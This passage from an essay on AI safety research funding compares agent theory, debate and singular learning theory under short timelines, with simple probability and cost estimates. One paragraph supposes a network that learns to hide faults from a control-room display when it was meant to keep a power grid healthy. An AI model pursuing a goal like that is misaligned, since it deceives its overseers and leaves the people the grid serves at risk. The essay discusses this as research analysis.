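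Ammann's programme avoids the problem by keeping people in charge of the checker, so no AI system has to certify its own reasoning. A second reply is that Löb's theorem is about proof, but developers approve new models with tests and statistics. Agent theorists can answer that a system judging its successor by evidence still needs a rule for when to trust a more capable reasoner. This answer matters more if people leave more of the design of new systems to AI.

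### Short timelines and trained networks

The main argument for putting other work first is that time may be short. Coefficient's head of AI safety thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software, and AI companies' revenue. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites applications from theorists who agree on "the need to move quickly" and from experimenters who want more rigour.

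A simple model shows how much timelines matter. Suppose a useful theory of goals would take ten years on average, an improvement to debate would take two, and each has a constant yearly chance of success. If powerful AI is three years away, the theory has a 26% chance of being ready in time (1 − e⁻⁰·³) and the improvement to debate has a 78% chance (1 − e⁻¹·⁵), so the theory would have to be three times as valuable to be an equally good bet. If powerful AI is equally likely to be three or fifteen years away, the chances are 52% and 89%, and the theory would have to be only 1.7 times as valuable.

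So short timelines are a good reason to give agent theory less, but not to give it almost nothing unless the funder is very sure of them, and Coefficient isn't. The same post describes its author's projections as uncertain and says most of the work is worth doing even if powerful AI is further off. One Coefficient team plans specifically for short timelines, while the others hedge across several possibilities. Agent theory would fit naturally into such a hedge, particularly because the first million dollars in a small field probably buys more than the hundredth million in a large one.

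Another argument for Resolution's approach is that its theory starts from the way developers actually train networks. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post to work on this, is one of its founders. He and his colleagues at Timaeus use singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of the region where its errors are low. A central formula, from the statistician Sumio Watanabe, gives each candidate solution a score of roughly

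nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error, and λ measures its effective complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference between two scores translates into odds.

Suppose a network could learn either to keep a power grid healthy or to keep the control-room display from showing faults, and both goals fit the training data equally well. The first terms are equal, so the result depends on λ. If the display goal's λ is lower by 0.5, then after a million examples the learner favours that goal by about 1,000 to 1 (e to the power of 0.5 × log 1,000,000). This result is directly relevant to which goal training would produce, and deriving it doesn't require describing an ideal agent.

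It does share some of agent theory's weaknesses, though. The formula holds for an ideal Bayesian learner with a great deal of data, while real training follows a single path from one set of parameters to the next, so the researchers at Timaeus also have to show that their mathematics applies to real networks. The formula also only compares solutions, so someone still has to recognise that one solution pursues a healthy grid and the other a clean display. That is easy in an invented example and very hard in a network with billions of parameters. A definition of a goal that people could apply to a network would help Murfet as much as Kosoy.

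Kosoy's approach has the opposite problem. It starts with agents and tries to work towards practical learning methods, but so far it has produced a fast algorithm only for a special case. Critics can fairly say this is far from a language model. She could reply that the early debate theorems were just as far from practice in 2018, and that AISI took them up anyway.

A funder who was wrong about this would lose little money. Supporting 30 agent theorists at $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, less than half a per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The funder would still have to find someone with the time and knowledge to tell good proposals from bad ones.
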